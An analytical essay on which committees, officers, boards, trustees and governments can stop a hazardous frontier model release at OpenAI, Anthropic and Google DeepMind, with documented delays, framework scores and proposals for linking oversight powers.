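The Safety and Security Committee could order a halt on the day it learned of the hazard, because its five members can meet by video, but it might not learn in time. In 2024 OpenAI promised that the company's leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, but in this scenario those leaders want to launch. No published rule requires anyone to send the committee a particular test result by a particular day. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and of the advisory group's recommendations, and one of them could call Kolter, though that would take some courage after October's dismissals.

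The chief executive has no right to overrule the committee. The Foundation's board, on which Altman has a vote, could replace the committee's members or narrow its authority. Narrowing its authority would require advance notice to California's attorney general. The Delaware Department of Justice is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but replacing one or two committee members might not count. A board that wanted to get around the committee would therefore do better to replace members than to narrow its authority, though several directors would have to agree to something that would look very bad in court.

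The attorneys general of Delaware and California could sue if OpenAI defied a halt. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025), "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit." A judge can issue a temporary order within days. But neither office has a right to hear about a hazard before launch. California's office meets OpenAI's senior executives once a quarter, so the chance of a regular meeting in any given week is about one in thirteen.

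OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with AI laws, also makes the directors of the company's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing the most serious risks under EU rules. It is unclear whether they could refuse a European launch, and the parent company could presumably replace them if they tried.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the release, so the chief executive can't properly launch the model without the officer hearing of the hazard. If the officer's refusal counts as a veto, the launch stops at once. The chief executive could dispute that the refusal is a veto, or appoint a more agreeable officer within days. The directors and trustees must receive the decision and the internal criticisms "promptly" after the chief executive and the officer approve the assessment, which might be only shortly before the launch.

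An officer who expected to lose could go to the board's safety and risk committee, although the policy gives no right to do so. The full board could probably meet within two days. At the time of Anthropic's listing, the trust had chosen three of the company's six known directors. With six directors present, an order to stop the release would need four votes, so the trust's three directors would have to persuade one of the others.

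The trustees could object the same day but would need weeks to change the board. They could act faster if Anthropic defends the release mainly by pointing to dangers that rivals' models already pose. That argument requires their approval, so they could block the launch by not answering.

If Google DeepMind's chief executive wants to launch the model, Alphabet's chief executive can stop the launch with a phone call. If both want to proceed, the remaining obstacles inside the company are the Launch Review forum and the body that has to approve a safety case for a model this dangerous. Either could refuse within a day, but their members report to executives, and Google hasn't published a rule against overruling a refusal.

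Google also has no published duty to tell Alphabet's directors about the hazard before launch. The directors who sit on its AGI Futures Council might hear of it, and the whole board could meet within a few days. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, could eventually vote to replace the rest of the board, but a clear objection from both would probably decide the matter on the first day.

Governments have few ordinary powers in that week. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that the US review of models before release is voluntary and expressly not an advance approval. The European Commission can use its evaluation powers only once a model is on the market.

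OpenAI's committee is therefore the only body outside management at any of the three companies with a clear right to stop this launch within a day without a full board vote. But it is also the most likely to hear about the hazard too late. Anthropic's officer would almost certainly know in time but has less protection from the chief executive.

### Who has delayed, restricted or withdrawn a model

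The documented cases give some idea of which of these routes people use in practice.

- **Two OpenAI models, before May 2026.** The Safety and Security Committee formally requested delays. The models, dates and reasons are unknown.
- **Anthropic's Mythos, 2026.** Anthropic's management limited access to it. Trustees reportedly encouraged this.
- **Anthropic's two most advanced models, June 12 to July 1, 2026.** The US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw them for 19 days, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).
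- **OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 2026.** OpenAI initially limited the release at the US government's request, as the same article describes.
- **OpenAI's internal training, July and August 2026.** After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer. It also temporarily stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It did not name who gave the orders.
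- **OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026.** Management delayed parts of the model's development and release. Whether the safety committee took part is unknown.
- **Anthropic's next models, November 30, 2026.** Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models.

On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical capabilities in its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would expand its safety testing and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after reaching that conclusion, but planned to let only a small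 group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work at first.

Executives made most of these decisions, often using evidence from their own safety researchers. Researchers may therefore have influenced many of the decisions, but OpenAI's committee is the only role in the table publicly documented as having ordered a delay. There is no such record for any trustee, safety officer, evaluator, team leader or council member. The committee is not known to have faced determined opposition.

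The Commerce Department's order is the clearest case of an outsider forcing a company to withdraw a model. Export controls are a poor tool for judging safety because they are designed to control which foreigners get a technology. The order may still have made the government's voluntary requests more persuasive. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the June 2026 executive order behind the review framework disclaims any licensing requirement. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had asked for no changes to Astra, so the review did not visibly affect that release.

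The list is probably skewed, because companies have good reason to publicise a pause that makes them look careful and little reason to announce that a safety officer blocked a launch. A release that managers drop after an objection may leave no public trace. The list is good evidence that executives sometimes choose to slow down, but it can't show how often someone else forces them to.

### How written oversight scores

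Until a dispute arises, outsiders mostly have to judge oversight from what companies write about it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

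The median score for risk governance, which includes decision-making, audit and board oversight, was 20%. A company that matched the best score on every governance criterion would have reached 75%. This 55-point gap was the largest of the four areas studied, but no company necessarily came close to 75%. If one company scored 80% on audit and 0% on board oversight, and another scored the reverse, each would average 40%, but their best scores together would average 80%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas parts of risk analysis for AI may still need to be invented. This is encouraging because companies can make some governance changes, such as appointing a risk officer, without new research.

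Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The median score across the twelve companies was zero, and seven of them scored zero on internal audit. Many of the written frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who made the final decision or held a veto.

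These scores measure written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues caution may not match what companies do. They assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Siméon Campos, one of Stelling's co-authors, led the earlier work that supplied the benchmark, so the scores partly reflect one group's view of good practice.

The more serious problem for this comparison is that the frameworks omit several of the strongest powers. The power of OpenAI's committee to halt a release appears in the company's agreement with California. Anthropic's trust gets its voting power from the company's charter, and the founders' control of Alphabet comes from its share classes.

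A framework can also score well for a weak power. Anthropic scored 75% for describing its officer's role well, but the description doesn't include protection from dismissal by the chief executive. The company has rewritten its policy several times since the study, so the score may not fit the current version.

Written policy still has some value as evidence. An employee can use a clear rule to argue that a manager has broken it, and outsiders can notice when a company weakens one. California can fine a developer for breaking its published framework, although Stelling and colleagues warn that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. A low score is probably more informative than a high one, because it suggests either that a power doesn't exist or that employees would have trouble finding out who holds it.

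### Powers that need each other

Several people in the table have a power that would achieve little without another power they lack. A release veto depends most on information. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a committee would halt 90% of the dangerous releases it knew about but learns of only 30% of them in time. It stops 27%. If its members were fearless enough to halt every dangerous release they knew about, it would stop 30%. If it instead learned of twice as many in time, it would stop 54%. The same reasoning applies to any overseer whose main problem is ignorance. OpenAI's committee would probably benefit more from getting test results earlier than from having braver members.

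Researchers' findings need to reach someone who can act on them. In its 2025 review of OpenAI's open model, METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. The researchers could improve the tests and the advisory group could recommend a delay, but neither could order one. The findings would have had more influence if the Safety and Security Committee had also been certain to receive them. Publication is a partial substitute because it also reaches legislators and shareholders, but it may come too late to affect the model in question.

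To use its power to dismiss a chief executive, a board needs a successor who will stay and evidence it can show employees. OpenAI's directors had neither in 2023, partly because preparing openly might have revealed their intentions. A board can avoid that risk by updating an emergency succession plan every year, since nobody would see a routine plan as a threat. Choosing directors takes similar preparation. Anthropic's trust went without its majority for months in 2026 because one of its board seats was empty. A short list of willing candidates would have helped the trust more than a stronger legal right to choose directors.

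Someone who holds a veto also needs protection from dismissal, or at least a career that doesn't depend on the post. Anthropic's officer may be able to refuse a release, but might be dismissed for it. Kolter is safer because he also has a university job, so losing the committee chair would not end his career. A frontier developer that wanted an employee to use a veto could easily afford to guarantee two years' salary after any dismissal that the board's independent directors had not approved.

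The same role should also carry both budget authority and access to models. Leike worked inside OpenAI but couldn't secure enough computing power. METR controls its own money but needs each company's permission to examine that company's most advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation has a claim to both but so far has no known safety staff to use them.

Giving all four powers to one trusted researcher would be a mistake. Fried and Reiter's warning about self-appointed guardians would apply fully to someone who could investigate a company, block its products and dismiss its chief executive without anyone's agreement. That person could also be wrong about a model. Different people can hold the powers and still use them together if they have duties to one another. For example, evaluators could send their findings directly to the safety committee, and the committee could be required to give the board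 written reasons for a long delay.

Deadlines would make those duties much more useful. OpenAI could promise to give its committee the full test results, including any disagreement within the Safety Advisory Group, at least ten days before every major launch. Final tests often run late, so the rule would sometimes delay a harmless model for a few days. In the scenario above, the hazard appeared seven days before launch, so the rule would have postponed the release by at least three days without anyone having to confront the chief executive.
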